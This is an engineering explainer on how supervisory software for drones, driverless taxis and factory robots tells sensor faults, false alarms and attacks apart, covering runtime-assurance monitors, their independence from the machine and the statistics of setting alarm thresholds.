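# Telling Faults and False Alarms from Attacks in Autonomous Machines under Operator Command

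## What the layer does and what it has to decide

Autonomous machines such as delivery drones, driverless taxis and factory robots steer themselves most of the time, but a human operator usually supervises them, often from another building and often many at once. Software helps the operator by tracking each machine and flagging odd behaviour. Identifying the cause is harder than flagging the behaviour. A loose antenna, a signal reflected off a glass tower and a hostile radio transmitter can all make a drone report the wrong position, and each requires a different response, sometimes within seconds.

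The adjudication layer is the software in a supervisory system that decides what an anomaly most likely is and who must act on it. An anomaly is any departure from expected behaviour, whatever its cause. "Adjudication layer" is a descriptive term, since the engineering literature has no settled name for this software.

### From the machine to the operator

The chain begins with a monitor, a component that compares what a machine does or reports with what its designers expect of it. For a drone flying north at ten metres per second, a simple motion model predicts that the satellite fix one second later will lie ten metres further north. If the receiver instead gives a point forty metres to the east, the monitor has a large residual, the difference between a measurement and its predicted value. Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in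 Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, write it as r(k) = y(k) − ŷ(k), where y(k) is the measurement at time step k and ŷ(k) is the prediction. In a healthy system that nobody is attacking, the residual comes only from measurement noise and small estimation errors, so it scatters around zero. The standard detector they start from scales each residual by its usual spread, so that five metres of disagreement counts for more when it comes from a precise sensor than from a coarse one, and raises an alarm when the result passes a threshold.

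Not every anomaly ends in a failure, as Kabaoglu and Sariel (2026) point out in *UAV-SEAD*, a collection of logs from 1,396 real drone flights. They describe wrong position estimates by their shape (a slow drift, a sudden jump, a jitter) and trace anomalies to hardware, software and the environment. They don't list attackers as a cause, though attackers can produce position errors with the same shapes.

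An alarm therefore carries little information. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that in electricity networks with many small generators, a detector can show that something is abnormal, but not what kind of abnormality it is. The adjudication layer gathers further evidence from other sensors, software logs and neighbouring machines, then returns a verdict on the cause. The verdict may be a fault (an accidental defect or failure in hardware, software or a sensor), an attack (deliberate interference with a machine's inputs, software or commands) or a false alarm (neither of these). If the evidence does not settle the matter, the verdict is "undetermined".

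Most cases start out undetermined because evidence takes time to collect. Ahsan and colleagues report that teams of analysts in the energy industry combine physical measurements with software records largely by hand, which is slow. A drone in flight cannot wait that long, so the layer can order a holding action, a safe manoeuvre such as slowing, hovering or landing, before anyone knows the cause. It can also escalate, which means passing the anomaly to a human operator for a decision. Some engineers use a design called runtime assurance, in which a monitor has the authority to take control from the machine's main software.

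Much of the literature uses "fault" more broadly. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error and includes malicious causes. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of research on keeping computer-controlled machinery safe under disturbance, also refers to "adversarial faults". The narrower sense suits an adjudication layer better because the layer has to decide whether the cause was an accident or an attack. The 2004 definition is still a useful warning that people infer causes and can infer them wrongly.

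### Four causes of one symptom

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Potential Sources of Sensor Data Anomalies for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the problem as finding a function f such that sⱼ = f(aᵢ), where aᵢ is a symptom in a car's sensor data and sⱼ is a possible source of it. One symptom can usually have several sources, so the symptom alone seldom identifies the right one, and f has to draw on other knowledge about the vehicle.

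Their list of sources consists of broken components, a failure to cope with the surroundings, cyber-attacks, and faulty or badly designed sensors. Sorting by remedy makes more sense for an adjudication layer. A broken motor and a broken sensor then fall into the same category, since both need repair. An attacker who deceives a sensor from outside calls for quite different measures from one who has got into the software, so these two cases need separate categories. A compromise is the state in which an attacker controls what some part of the machine reports or does.

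| Cause | How it could make a drone's position jump | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise or an unusual environment | Satellite signals bounce off a building on their way to the receiver | Carry on |
| Fault | The receiver's hardware or software breaks down | Repair |
| False inputs to a healthy machine | Someone broadcasts counterfeit satellite signals | Distrust the sensor |
| Compromised software or commands | Altered software reports a position the drone never had | Isolate the machine |

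In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out its traffic lights, creating an unusual environment on a large scale for Waymo's driverless taxis. The taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage. The cars were working properly, and the right response was to carry on, which they mostly did. But under a cautious rule from the early days of the service, a car would sometimes ask a human for confirmation first, and the outage caused a backlog of these requests. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion, and Waymo eventually paused the service and had its cars pull over. It is now giving the fleet information about regional outages so that the cars cross dark junctions more decisively.

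The power cut was also a common-cause event, meaning one that triggers alarms in many machines at once. Such events are hard to manage under any arrangement that handles machines one by one. According to a commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford's law school, some of the stalled taxis were blocking others, so someone might have had to free particular cars before the rest could move.

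The remedy for a fault is a repair that fixes the actual defect. On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones cut power to their propellers in mid-air over a test range in Oregon after their software registered them as landed. One was at 217 feet and the other, four minutes later, was at 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carried a Bloomberg report, attributed the crashes to a software update that had made the drones' lidar (laser-ranging) sensors more susceptible to rain. It also said the MK30 lacked a backup sensor found on the previous model, which left one fewer measurement to compare. But the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found in its final report that there was no rain in the area that day, according to Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.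 The board's record of one of the crashes, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update and does not mention rain. An operator who believed the rain account might have kept flying the drones in dry weather without fixing the defect.

A machine can be in good working order and still receive false inputs. In May 2026 Ukrainian drones strayed into the Baltic states because Russian transmitters in Kaliningrad were broadcasting counterfeit satellite signals, according to Defense News' *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (2026). One hit an oil depot in Latvia, and a Romanian F-16 shot down another over Estonia. Jamming, which drowns the satellite signal in noise, is easy to notice because the receiver loses its fix. Spoofing, the use of counterfeit signals, leaves the receiver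 with a fix that looks genuine. A technician who later examined the receiver would find it working, and a replacement would go astray in the same place. It helps to stop using the satellite fix and steer by other sensors. Dismissing a discrepancy between the fix and those sensors as noise is the dangerous mistake, since the drone then keeps correcting its course towards the wrong place.

Once an attacker controls a machine's controller, the response has to go beyond distrusting one sensor. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* (2026) describes a flaw in the operating system of Universal Robots' factory arms that could give an intruder on the same network complete control of a robot's controller. The maker has issued a patch, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attacks that had used the flaw. A compromised controller could move the arm wrongly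 and report that it had moved correctly, so its readings and logs are no longer good evidence. The response is to bring the machine to a safe stop, cut it off from the network and restore its software from a clean copy. Recalibrating the arm would leave the intruder in place, possibly with a route to the other robots on the factory floor.

Commands can go wrong even when the machine's own software is intact. PC Gamer's *Guy accidentally takes command of 7,000 robots* (2026) reports that Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to drive his DJI vacuum cleaner with a game controller and found that he had access to about 7,000 others, because DJI's servers did not check permissions properly. He meant no harm, so this was a fault, though an attacker could have used it. In 2024, intruders took over vacuum cleaners made by Ecovacs and used them to spy on their owners and shout abuse. A monitor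 that checked only motors and sensors would have detected little wrong in either case, because the machines were obeying the commands they received.

The four causes are less clearly separated in practice than in the table. Bulusu has a separate class for mismatches between a model and reality, such as when a drone takes on a heavier load. If only the monitor's model is still based on the old weight, the residual grows although nothing has broken, and the alarm is false. If the flight controller's settings are also based on the old weight, the drone may become unstable, which is a fault. Bulusu notes that attackers can deliberately shape a disturbance to match an estimator's noise model, and that many attacks are precise and intermittent, which makes them hard to tell from natural disturbances by statistics alone.

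Xue and colleagues warn that the wrong remedy may make the damage worse, and Ahsan and colleagues that operators who mistake an attack for a fault often recover badly and leave the system more exposed. Both claims are plausible, but neither paper measures how much harm a wrong verdict generally does. Accident investigations offer stronger evidence, though from single cases. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, describes the destroyer USS John S McCain's collision with a tanker near Singapore in 2017. Steering control had passed from one station on the bridge to another without the helmsman realising it. The crew fought a steering failure that did not exist while the ship turned into traffic, and ten sailors died. The case shows a trained crew treating a working machine as a broken one despite having the right information in front of them. It does not carry over directly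 to drones, because the ship was crewed and investigators also faulted the design of its touch-screen controls.

### The older meaning of "adjudicator"

Engineers who build fault-tolerant systems, which keep working when parts of them fail, already use the word "adjudicator". They often run several versions of a component side by side and compare the results. Di Giandomenico and Strigini (1990), in *Adjudicators for Diverse-Redundant Components*, gave the name to the mechanism that derives a single correct result from those versions. The simplest kind is a voter that takes the majority result. Their more general adjudicator can also use what engineers know about the probability of errors in each version.

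That reliance on probabilities suits accidental errors. Suppose three altimeters each give a wrong reading once in a thousand times, independently. The chance that two or more are wrong together is about three in a million, so a majority vote is nearly always safe. But someone who feeds the same false signal to two of them makes them wrong together every time, and the vote then discards the one correct reading. Avižienis and colleagues write that researchers studying dependable systems had learned that non-malicious faults were only part of the problem, and that their own classification first included malicious faults in a 1992 book.

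Di Giandomenico (2026), in *Fault/intrusion tolerance through Metamorphic Diversity*, has since extended adjudication to attacks. In her scheme, the redundant programs compute different but mathematically related things. For example, since sin(π + x) = −sin(x), one program can compute sin(x) and another sin(π + x), and their answers should be equal and opposite. To get a false answer accepted, an intruder must corrupt several programs consistently, which requires knowing how their answers relate. In her preliminary analysis, an attack on ordinary redundant versions that tolerate f corrupted programs takes c_s + (f + 1)c_i of effort, where c_s is the effort of learning what the programs compute and c_i the effort of subverting one of them. Giving the programs related inputs, as in the sine example, adds f·c_r, where c_r is the effort of learning one relation. She says the main limitation is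 that the scheme needs more relations as f grows.

Even in this form, an adjudicator only has to find the right result, and its output is the same whether the rejected answer came from noise, a defect or an intruder. An adjudication layer's main task is to determine which of these was the cause, because the response depends on it.

### An invented fleet

In an invented example, a company runs 50 inspection drones, each flying 8 hours a day, for a total of 400 flight hours a day. Real faults occur once per 1,000 flight hours and attacks once per 50,000. Each drone estimates its position from satellite signals, from inertial sensors that add up its accelerations and turns, and from a camera that follows features on the ground. One drone's satellite position begins to disagree with its inertial and camera estimates.

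## Placing the monitor outside the machine it watches

A drone's autopilot could itself check for disagreements like the one in the invented fleet, but a fault or intruder that corrupts the autopilot could also suppress its warnings. Engineers can reduce this risk by building the monitor as a separate component with the authority to intervene.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which has four parts. The main controller normally flies the mission. It performs well but is too complex to prove safe, perhaps because it contains a neural network. The backup controller can do much less, for example only brake and land, but is simple enough to verify thoroughly. A monitor tracks the machine's state, and a switch determines which controller's commands reach the motors. When the machine nears an unsafe state, the monitor switches control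 to the backup, and in many versions it switches back once the danger has passed.

The monitor has to act early because machines have inertia. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has hit nothing yet but can no longer stop in time. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. A drone that approaches a wall at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If the monitor checks once a second, the drone may cover another 10 metres before the switch, so the trigger has to lie at least 20 metres from the wall. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used proof-checking software to establish general conditions under which a Simplex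 system stays safe. Their proofs treat the main controller as a black box, apart from assumptions such as a maximum speed, and yield limits on how long the monitor may wait between samples.

In May 2016 a system of this type saved a student F-16 pilot who had passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The pilot was the unverified main controller. His aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the automatic ground-collision system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

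Simplex, which switches controllers, is one form of runtime assurance. Other forms alter a dangerous command as little as possible. None of these methods requires diagnosing the cause of the danger. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a Simplex design for drones in which the backup controller takes over when the drone breaches its safety limits, whether the cause is a fault or an attack. Runtime assurance can therefore give an adjudication layer an alarm and a holding action, but it doesn't determine whether the cause is a fault or an attack.

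### What makes a monitor worth having

ASTM International, a standards body, has standardised runtime assurance for aircraft in F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*. The main controller is the "Complex Function", and four other parts surround it. The Input Manager checks incoming data for impossible values and for consistency with other measurements. The Safety Monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with a trigger threshold, which lies inside the limits the aircraft must never cross. Once behaviour passes the threshold, the RTA (run-time assurance) Switch hands control to a Recovery Function, such as an automatic landing.

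The machine is protected only in situations where at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and at least one recovery function works. Let M₁, M₂, … be the sets of situations in which each monitor can detect misbehaviour, and R₁, R₂, … those in which each recovery function works. The covered set is then (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …). For example, a drone whose only recovery function is to land is unprotected over a lake, even if its monitor is excellent.

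The standard's 2017 edition urged manufacturers to minimise nuisance triggers because these undermine users' confidence and disrupt operations. The current edition recommends setting a threshold that gives an acceptable false-alarm rate and including that rate in the specification of the wider system. Both points are best practice, so a system can comply without following them. The clause gives no figure for an acceptable rate. In January 2025, ASTM began drafting a further guide, whose outline notes that existing standards do not sufficiently address failures that arise when components work together.

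*Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, by Neogi, Young and Dill at NASA, sets out when a monitor is useful. Engineers must be able to state clearly which properties it checks, for example "stay inside this boundary" rather than "fly sensibly". The monitor must be independent of the system it watches and interfere with it as little as possible. Engineers must also show that it checks the right properties correctly, and they need stronger evidence that the monitor works than they have for the watched system. Finally, there must be an action that reliably keeps the machine safe or returns it to safety, backed by equally strong evidence.

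### Checking the backup plan in flight

Verifying a backup controller in advance can be very difficult, especially for machines with complicated dynamics. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification with a check during operation. Suppose a drone's main controller proposes to fly forward for the next tenth of a second. The backup controller extends this command into a complete plan to fly forward, brake and land. A decision module, acting as the monitor, then simulates the plan. If the plan keeps the drone safe indefinitely, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan fails or the simulation takes too long, the module continues with the plan it stored one step earlier.

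The safety proof is that the drone starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one, even if both controllers produce nonsense. In a simulation of 15 F-16s crossing a circle, two aircraft collided when neural networks flew them directly. With the checks in place, all the aircraft stayed 1,500 feet apart.

The proof still assumes a correct decision module, an accurate model of how the machine moves, a safe plan at the start and correct knowledge of the machine's current state. The last assumption is the most likely to fail for a drone with a false satellite fix. A plan that is safe from the position the receiver reports may lead into a wall from the drone's real position.

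### NASA's flight tests

*Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management*, by Ancel, Young and colleagues, describes an independent monitor that NASA's Langley Research Center tested on a small eight-rotor drone with a commercial autopilot. The monitoring software ran on separate onboard computers. One unit, Safeguard, had its own isolated hardware and met a stricter software standard. It monitored the boundary of the permitted flying area and continuously predicted where the drone would fall if it lost all power. Other functions tracked the battery, motors, radio links, satellite reception, nearby obstacles and the number of people below.

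Each hazard had a preset response. The aircraft was to land immediately if satellite reception was poor or the battery was low, fly to an assigned landing point if it lost the control link, and hover if an obstacle was nearby. When several hazards coincided, the software chose the most urgent response and checked that the autopilot could carry it out.

The remote pilot could see the monitor's observations, its alerts and any action it selected. According to Neogi and colleagues, an early warning from Safeguard made the drone hold its position until the pilot decided how to proceed. A more urgent alert made the drone land at once and notified the pilot. The pilot could override these actions, but only while the radio links worked.

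In *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, Ancel, Moore and colleagues report bench tests of 92 simulated cases, which exposed a design error that they fixed, and 115 drone flights. The software only recorded what it would have done on the first 61 flights, between August 2021 and July 2022, but could command the autopilot on the other 54, which ended in October 2023. During one of these later flights, the drone hovered twice near virtual buildings and turned towards its landing point as it approached a virtual crowd. When a denser crowd and a narrow gap between buildings later set off two alarms together, the software correctly prioritised landing over hovering, and the drone began an immediate landing. Across the tests, the autopilot carried out commands almost immediately in nearly all cases.

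These are good results for a system that has to pick a preset action quickly. They are weaker evidence about real accidents, since the buildings and crowds were virtual and the hazards did not include an attacker. The drone also had no separate backup controller. Every response was a mode of the same commercial autopilot, so it might not have worked if the autopilot had lost control of the aircraft or an intruder had taken the autopilot over. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge the loss-of-control problem and write that a full system would have an independent controller.

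### What an attacker changes

Runtime assurance was developed mainly for accidental errors, where independence mostly means that two components are unlikely to fail together by chance. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that a design flaw can affect every identical copy at once, and that different algorithms or sensors make shared failures less likely. An attacker, however, can deliberately look for whatever the machine and its monitor have in common.

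A monitor often shares sensors with the machine it watches. In the 2018 drone framework, both controllers receive the same sensor data. NASA's drone assessed its satellite reception by the number of satellites and an estimate of precision, both of which can appear normal while a receiver is following counterfeit signals. Its obstacle monitor relied on the position from the navigation system. In the invented fleet, a false position could mislead both an autopilot and a monitor of this kind without triggering an alarm.

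*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) shows when a monitor can withstand false measurements. Earlier guarantees assumed that its measurements were accurate or wrong only at random. When an attacker controls up to q measurements and there is no noise, the guarantee holds if and only if the monitor could still tell safe from unsafe after losing any 2q of them. The number doubles because nobody knows in advance which readings are false. If two altimeters disagree, either could be wrong, so the monitor needs three altimeters to withstand one false one.

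When the condition fails, an attacker can make a safe flight and a dangerous one produce identical readings. No amount of computing power can tell them apart, so a monitor that has to choose between the two will either interrupt safe flights or miss dangerous ones. A more cautious monitor can intervene whenever the readings fit any unsafe state. This protects the machine, but an attacker who can push the machine near its safety limits can force it to stop or land at will.

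The lesson for placement from Al-Eryani's study of mobile phone networks applies to drones, though the exact numbers do not. If the measurements that an attacker cannot influence are enough on their own to distinguish safe from unsafe, the monitor still works even when all the others are false. In the modelled network, three such measurements raised the number of false measurements the monitor could tolerate from two to six. Digital signatures cannot replace these measurements, because a genuine receiver can sign and send a position that it calculated from counterfeit signals.

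If the monitor shares a processor with the software it watches, an intruder who controls that processor can switch the monitor off or change its results. *S3A* (2012) describes a form of Simplex that runs the backup controller and decision module on a separate chip to counter malware in the main controller. Its monitor checks the state of the computer as well as the physical machine.

*Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre in Abu Dhabi, proposes a lighter arrangement for drone fleets called "secure runtime assurance". The monitor runs in its own virtual machine, an isolated software environment on the drone's mission computer. This saves weight and power, but a flaw in the software that isolates the virtual machine could expose the monitor. TII also proposes a second flight controller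 that watches the first and can take over if an intruder compromises it.

On a shared network, an intruder may be able to block the monitor's warnings, so a lack of warnings should never be taken as a sign that nothing is wrong. NASA's risk software sensibly reported missing data when an expected message arrived late.

Shared update channels are easy to overlook because they play no part in normal operation. Amazon's drones crashed in Oregon because of an unintended error in a software update, and a monitor that took its altitude from the same updated software would probably have repeated the error. A malicious update could disable both the machine and the monitor. *S3A* rules out remote updates and leaves updating to trusted engineers, which would be slow for a large fleet. Giving the monitor its own update key and updating it on a different day from the machine would be a more practical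 compromise.

### Onboard, on the ground or both

Moving the monitor to a ground station puts it beyond the reach of an intruder who controls only the drone. It also adds delay and makes the monitor dependent on the radio link.

| Placement | Delay | Independence | If the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard | Shortest; NASA's functions ran about one to five times a second | Good only with separate hardware and sensors | Keeps working, but cannot reach the operator |
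| Ground | Adds transmission time in both directions | Good only with evidence from outside the drone | Loses its data and its means of control |
| Split | Fast reaction onboard, slower analysis on the ground | An attacker has to defeat both parts | The onboard part keeps working |

Link failures are a practical concern for a ground-based monitor. On another of NASA's flights, the telemetry signal faded and the autopilot headed for a landing point by itself. The pilot halted the drone and waited about a minute for the signal to recover. In that time, a drone that kept flying at 10 metres per second would cover about 600 metres while the monitor could not rely on its data.

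Distance alone does not make a ground monitor independent. Al-Eryani shows that a monitor that reads only messages from the components it checks cannot tolerate even one corrupted source. A ground station that receives only a drone's own reports has much the same weakness if an intruder controls those reports. The station needs something else to compare them with, such as a radar track.

Splitting the monitor between the drone and the ground suits the invented fleet best. An onboard monitor can compare the satellite fix with the inertial and camera estimates and slow the drone within a second or so, while software on the ground gathers evidence about the cause. TII proposes a similar division among individual drones, a more capable drone that collects reports from its neighbours, and a ground station. Each drone handles its own minor calibration errors, while an attack on the whole fleet's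 control system goes straight to the ground station.

### What the monitor must not share

Small drones can rarely carry two of everything, so designers may have to accept some shared parts. Each one is a place where a single attack could defeat both the machine and its monitor. At a minimum, the two should not share:

- all the sensors that could reveal the danger. The monitor needs enough evidence from outside the attacker's likely reach to tell safe from unsafe.
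- a processor or operating system.
- the only route by which a warning can travel. A missing message should itself raise an alarm.
- an update channel, its signing keys or the accounts that control it.
- the only means of acting. The backup has to work even when the main controller ignores its commands.

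## Setting the alarm threshold

Each drone in the invented fleet has an onboard monitor that compares every satellite fix with the position it predicts for the drone. The two never match exactly, so the designers have to decide how large a difference should raise an alarm. The monitors on the fleet's 50 drones make more than a million comparisons a day, so a small change in the threshold can have large effects.

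### Turning a disagreement into a number

Many monitors make their predictions with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that continually estimates a machine's state, such as its position and velocity, and the uncertainty of that estimate. At each step, the filter predicts the next measurement from a motion model and the latest command, then corrects its estimate when the real measurement arrives. *A Safety Constrained Control Framework for UAVs in GPS Denied Environment* (Wan, Kim and colleagues, 2019) calculates a drone's residual by subtracting the predicted position from the satellite position. It bases the prediction on the previous estimate because the current one already includes the new satellite position and would partly agree with it.

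For a drone's horizontal position, the residual r has two entries, metres east and metres north. Its covariance matrix Σ describes how much each entry normally varies and how the two vary together. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, give it as Σ = CPCᵀ + R, where P is the uncertainty of the estimated state, C converts a state into the measurement it should produce, and R is the sensor noise. Σ therefore accounts for uncertainty in the prediction as well as sensor noise. Some attacks leave no residual, as Xue and colleagues show, so no threshold can catch them.

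### Detecting jumps and persistent errors

The chi-square test reduces the residual to a single number, z = rᵀΣ⁻¹r, and raises an alarm when z exceeds a threshold α. If the residual's two components are independent and each has a standard deviation of 3 metres, z is the squared distance between fix and prediction divided by 9. With Gaussian (bell-curve) noise and no fault or attack, z averages 2 and exceeds α with probability e^(−α/2). A false-alarm probability of 1 in 100,000 per test therefore requires α = 2 ln(100,000), or about 23.0, which corresponds to a distance of 3√23.0, or about 14.4 metres. A fix 12 metres east and 5 metres north of the prediction gives z = 18.8 and no alarm, while a fix 12 metres east and 9 metres north gives z = 25 and raises the alarm.

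Because the test does not use earlier measurements, it is slow to detect small, persistent errors. Suppose the fix is consistently 6 metres off while the prediction stays correct. Noise pushes the disagreement past 14.4 metres in about 0.4% of tests, so at one test per second the alarm takes about four minutes on average.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence instead:

S_k = max(0, S_(k−1) + z_k − d)

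Here z_k is the chi-square value at step k and d is a constant the designer chooses. The monitor raises an alarm when S_k passes a threshold, then resets the sum to zero. Without d, noise alone would eventually push the sum past any threshold, because z_k is never negative. Murguia and Ruths prove that the sum stays bounded in normal operation if d is larger than the number of measurements, which is 2 in this example. Setting d only just above 2 makes the detector sensitive to small errors, including mistakes in the designer's noise model, while setting it far above 2 can hide real faults and attacks.

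No simple formula gives the CUSUM threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate, so Murguia and Ruths calculate it numerically. With d = 3, a threshold of about 31 gives an average of 100,000 tests between false alarms, the same as the chi-square test above. A steady 6-metre error raises the average of z from 2 to 6, so the sum climbs by about 3 per second and triggers an alarm in under 12 seconds on average. The CUSUM is only slightly worse than the chi-square test at detecting sudden errors, since a disagreement of 18 metres triggers an alarm immediately.

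*Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (Tunga, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) describes a compromise that sums only the most recent values of z. The designer can calculate its threshold directly from the chi-squared distribution. For a ten-second window in the drone example, the threshold is about 59. A steady 6-metre error raises the sum to an average of 60 once it fills the window, so this detector takes about as long as the CUSUM to detect it.

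### Trading delay against false alarms

A designer can make any of these detectors faster by accepting more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a signal whose average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at sample 500, too little to notice by eye. A CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detects the shift 60 samples later. With a threshold of 1, it would detect the shift much sooner, but it also gives a false alarm at sample 112.

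There is a limit to how good the bargain can be. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, review the result that, when false alarms are rare, the average delay of any detector is at least about (log γ)/I. Here γ is the average number of tests between false alarms, and I, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the data look after the change. For a steady error of μ metres along one axis with a standard deviation of 3 metres, I = μ²/18. With one test per second and γ = 100,000, the formula gives these delays:

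| Steady error | Shortest average delay | Extra delay to make false alarms ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 6 seconds | 1 second |
| 3 m | 23 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 1 m | 207 seconds | 41 seconds |

Reducing false alarms delays detection less when the error is large than when it is small. To reach the limit, a detector needs the statistical distribution of the data both before and after the change. The classical CUSUM uses these distributions to calculate how much more likely each measurement is after the change than before it, and adds up the logarithms of these ratios. The version based on z doesn't need the size or direction of the error, but takes nearly twice as long to detect a 6-metre error.

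The slower version is usually better for a monitor that has to deal with attackers. Murguia and Ruths point out that an attacker can produce any pattern of measurements, so a detector tuned to one pattern may miss others. Even without an attacker, the assumption of a single known distribution before and after the change is extremely oversimplified in practice, according to *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026).

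### False alarms across the fleet

At a chi-square threshold of 23.0, each test has a 1 in 100,000 chance of raising a false alarm. With one test per second, the fleet's 400 flight hours a day amount to 1.44 million tests, which produce 14.4 false alarms a day. At the fleet's assumed rates, there are 0.4 faults and 0.008 attacks a day. If the monitor detects 95% of each, it raises about 0.38 alarms a day for faults and 0.0076 for attacks. About 2.6% of all alarms are then caused by a fault or an attack, and about one in 1,900 is caused by an attack.

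The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but satellite errors often last several seconds, so one bad reading tends to follow another. If each test still has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, the daily average remains 14.4, but the alarms come in bursts. An operator might see three or four bursts a day instead of 14 separate alarms.

The assumption of Gaussian noise matters more. Under this assumption, raising the threshold from 14.4 to 16.5 metres would cut false alarms to about 0.39 a day, and half of all alarms would be real. But large errors are often much more common than a Gaussian model predicts. *Real-Time Sensor Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Connected Automated Vehicle Sensors* (Wang, Masoud and Khojandi, 2020) reports that a time delay in its car-following model made the residuals non-Gaussian and the standard chi-square test unsuitable, and that a machine-learning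 model trained on normal driving worked better.

Recorded flights are a safer basis for the threshold than the formula. *OT-DETECT* (2026), a method for detecting attacks on computer-controlled machinery, also sets its threshold from data recorded in normal operation. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the invented company would need about 280 flight hours to observe ten false alarms, and it flies that much in less than a day. Checking the rate at the 16.5-metre threshold equally well would take nearly a month of flights.

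False alarms can also be dangerous. Wang and colleagues give the example of a car that receives data about sudden braking ahead, mistakes the abrupt change for a fault or an attack, and discards the data. The car may then fail to brake in time. A monitor that ignores a sensor after an alarm therefore needs a higher threshold than one that only starts an investigation.

### Errors that pass by themselves

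Temporary sensor faults can cause false alarms, as noise does. A satellite receiver in a tunnel or among tall buildings may give wrong readings for a few seconds and then recover without help. Park, Ivanov and colleagues (2015) call this a transient fault in *Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults*. For an adjudication layer, an alarm about such a fault usually counts as false, because nothing needs repair. If each drone in the fleet received reflected signals for five seconds once every two flight hours, the fleet would have 200 episodes a day and up to 1,000 extra alarms.

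Park and colleagues define each sensor's error allowance with three numbers: the largest error that counts as normal, the length of a sliding window, and how many readings in that window may have larger errors. They tested the idea on the LandShark, a wheeled robot that measures its speed ten times a second with a satellite receiver and a rotation sensor on each side. In a five-second window of 50 readings, they allowed up to 9 satellite readings with errors above 0.19 metres per second and up to 11 left-wheel readings with errors above 0.195.

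Since the true speed is unknown, the method compares sensors in pairs. If the two speeds differ by more than 0.385 metres per second, the sum of the two normal errors, at least one must be wrong. The monitor raises an alarm when a window contains more than 20 such conflicts, the combined allowance for the pair. If at most one of the three sensors is bad, the bad sensor is the one that exceeds this allowance with both of the others.

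The researchers set the allowances using data from four minutes of driving on grass, asphalt and snow, where slipping tyres caused transient faults. They then recorded 17 more runs and added simulated attacks to the data. The percentages below are shares of all tests.

| Detector | False alarms | Constant error detected | Random error detected | Stealthy attack detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for transient faults | 0.06% | 63% | 5% | 0% |
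| 1-second window | 0.64% | 99.7% | 36% | 0.5% |
| 5-second window | 0% | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| 20-second window | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The detector without an allowance had to treat much larger errors as normal to avoid constant alarms, so it missed many attacks. Longer windows reduced both false alarms and missed attacks but added some delay. The 17 runs total only about 14 minutes of driving, however, which is far too little to show how often false alarms would occur in 400 flight hours a day.

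None of the detectors reliably caught the stealthy attack, in which the attacker based the false readings on the other sensors' readings. In *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems in the Presence of Transient Sensor Faults*, Park, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) later simulated systems with 15 sensors, seven of them under attack, and some versions of the method could then detect the attack. They suggest that it is harder for an attacker to stay consistent with so many sensors, but few small drones carry 15 sensors that measure the same thing.

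The method also treats permanent faults and attacks the same way. Its alarm means that the error is not going away on its own, which rules out many false alarms, but an adjudication layer must still decide whether the cause is a fault or an attack.

To filter out brief errors, Wan and colleagues instead multiply the old sum by a forgetting factor δ between 0 and 1 before adding the new z, and set the threshold at the chi-square threshold divided by 1 − δ. The alarm therefore sounds only when a weighted average of recent z values exceeds the chi-square threshold. This suppresses short spikes, but it can also miss steady errors. In the drone example, a steady 6-metre error gives an average z of 6, well below 23.0. Despite its name, this version of the CUSUM is poor at catching small persistent errors unless the designer lowers the threshold.

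### Adjusting to the time left before harm

Tolerating brief errors delays the alarm. If the invented monitor allows five bad fixes in any 20 seconds, a five-second reflection causes no alarm, but a real jump goes unreported until the sixth second. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on how close the drone is to danger.

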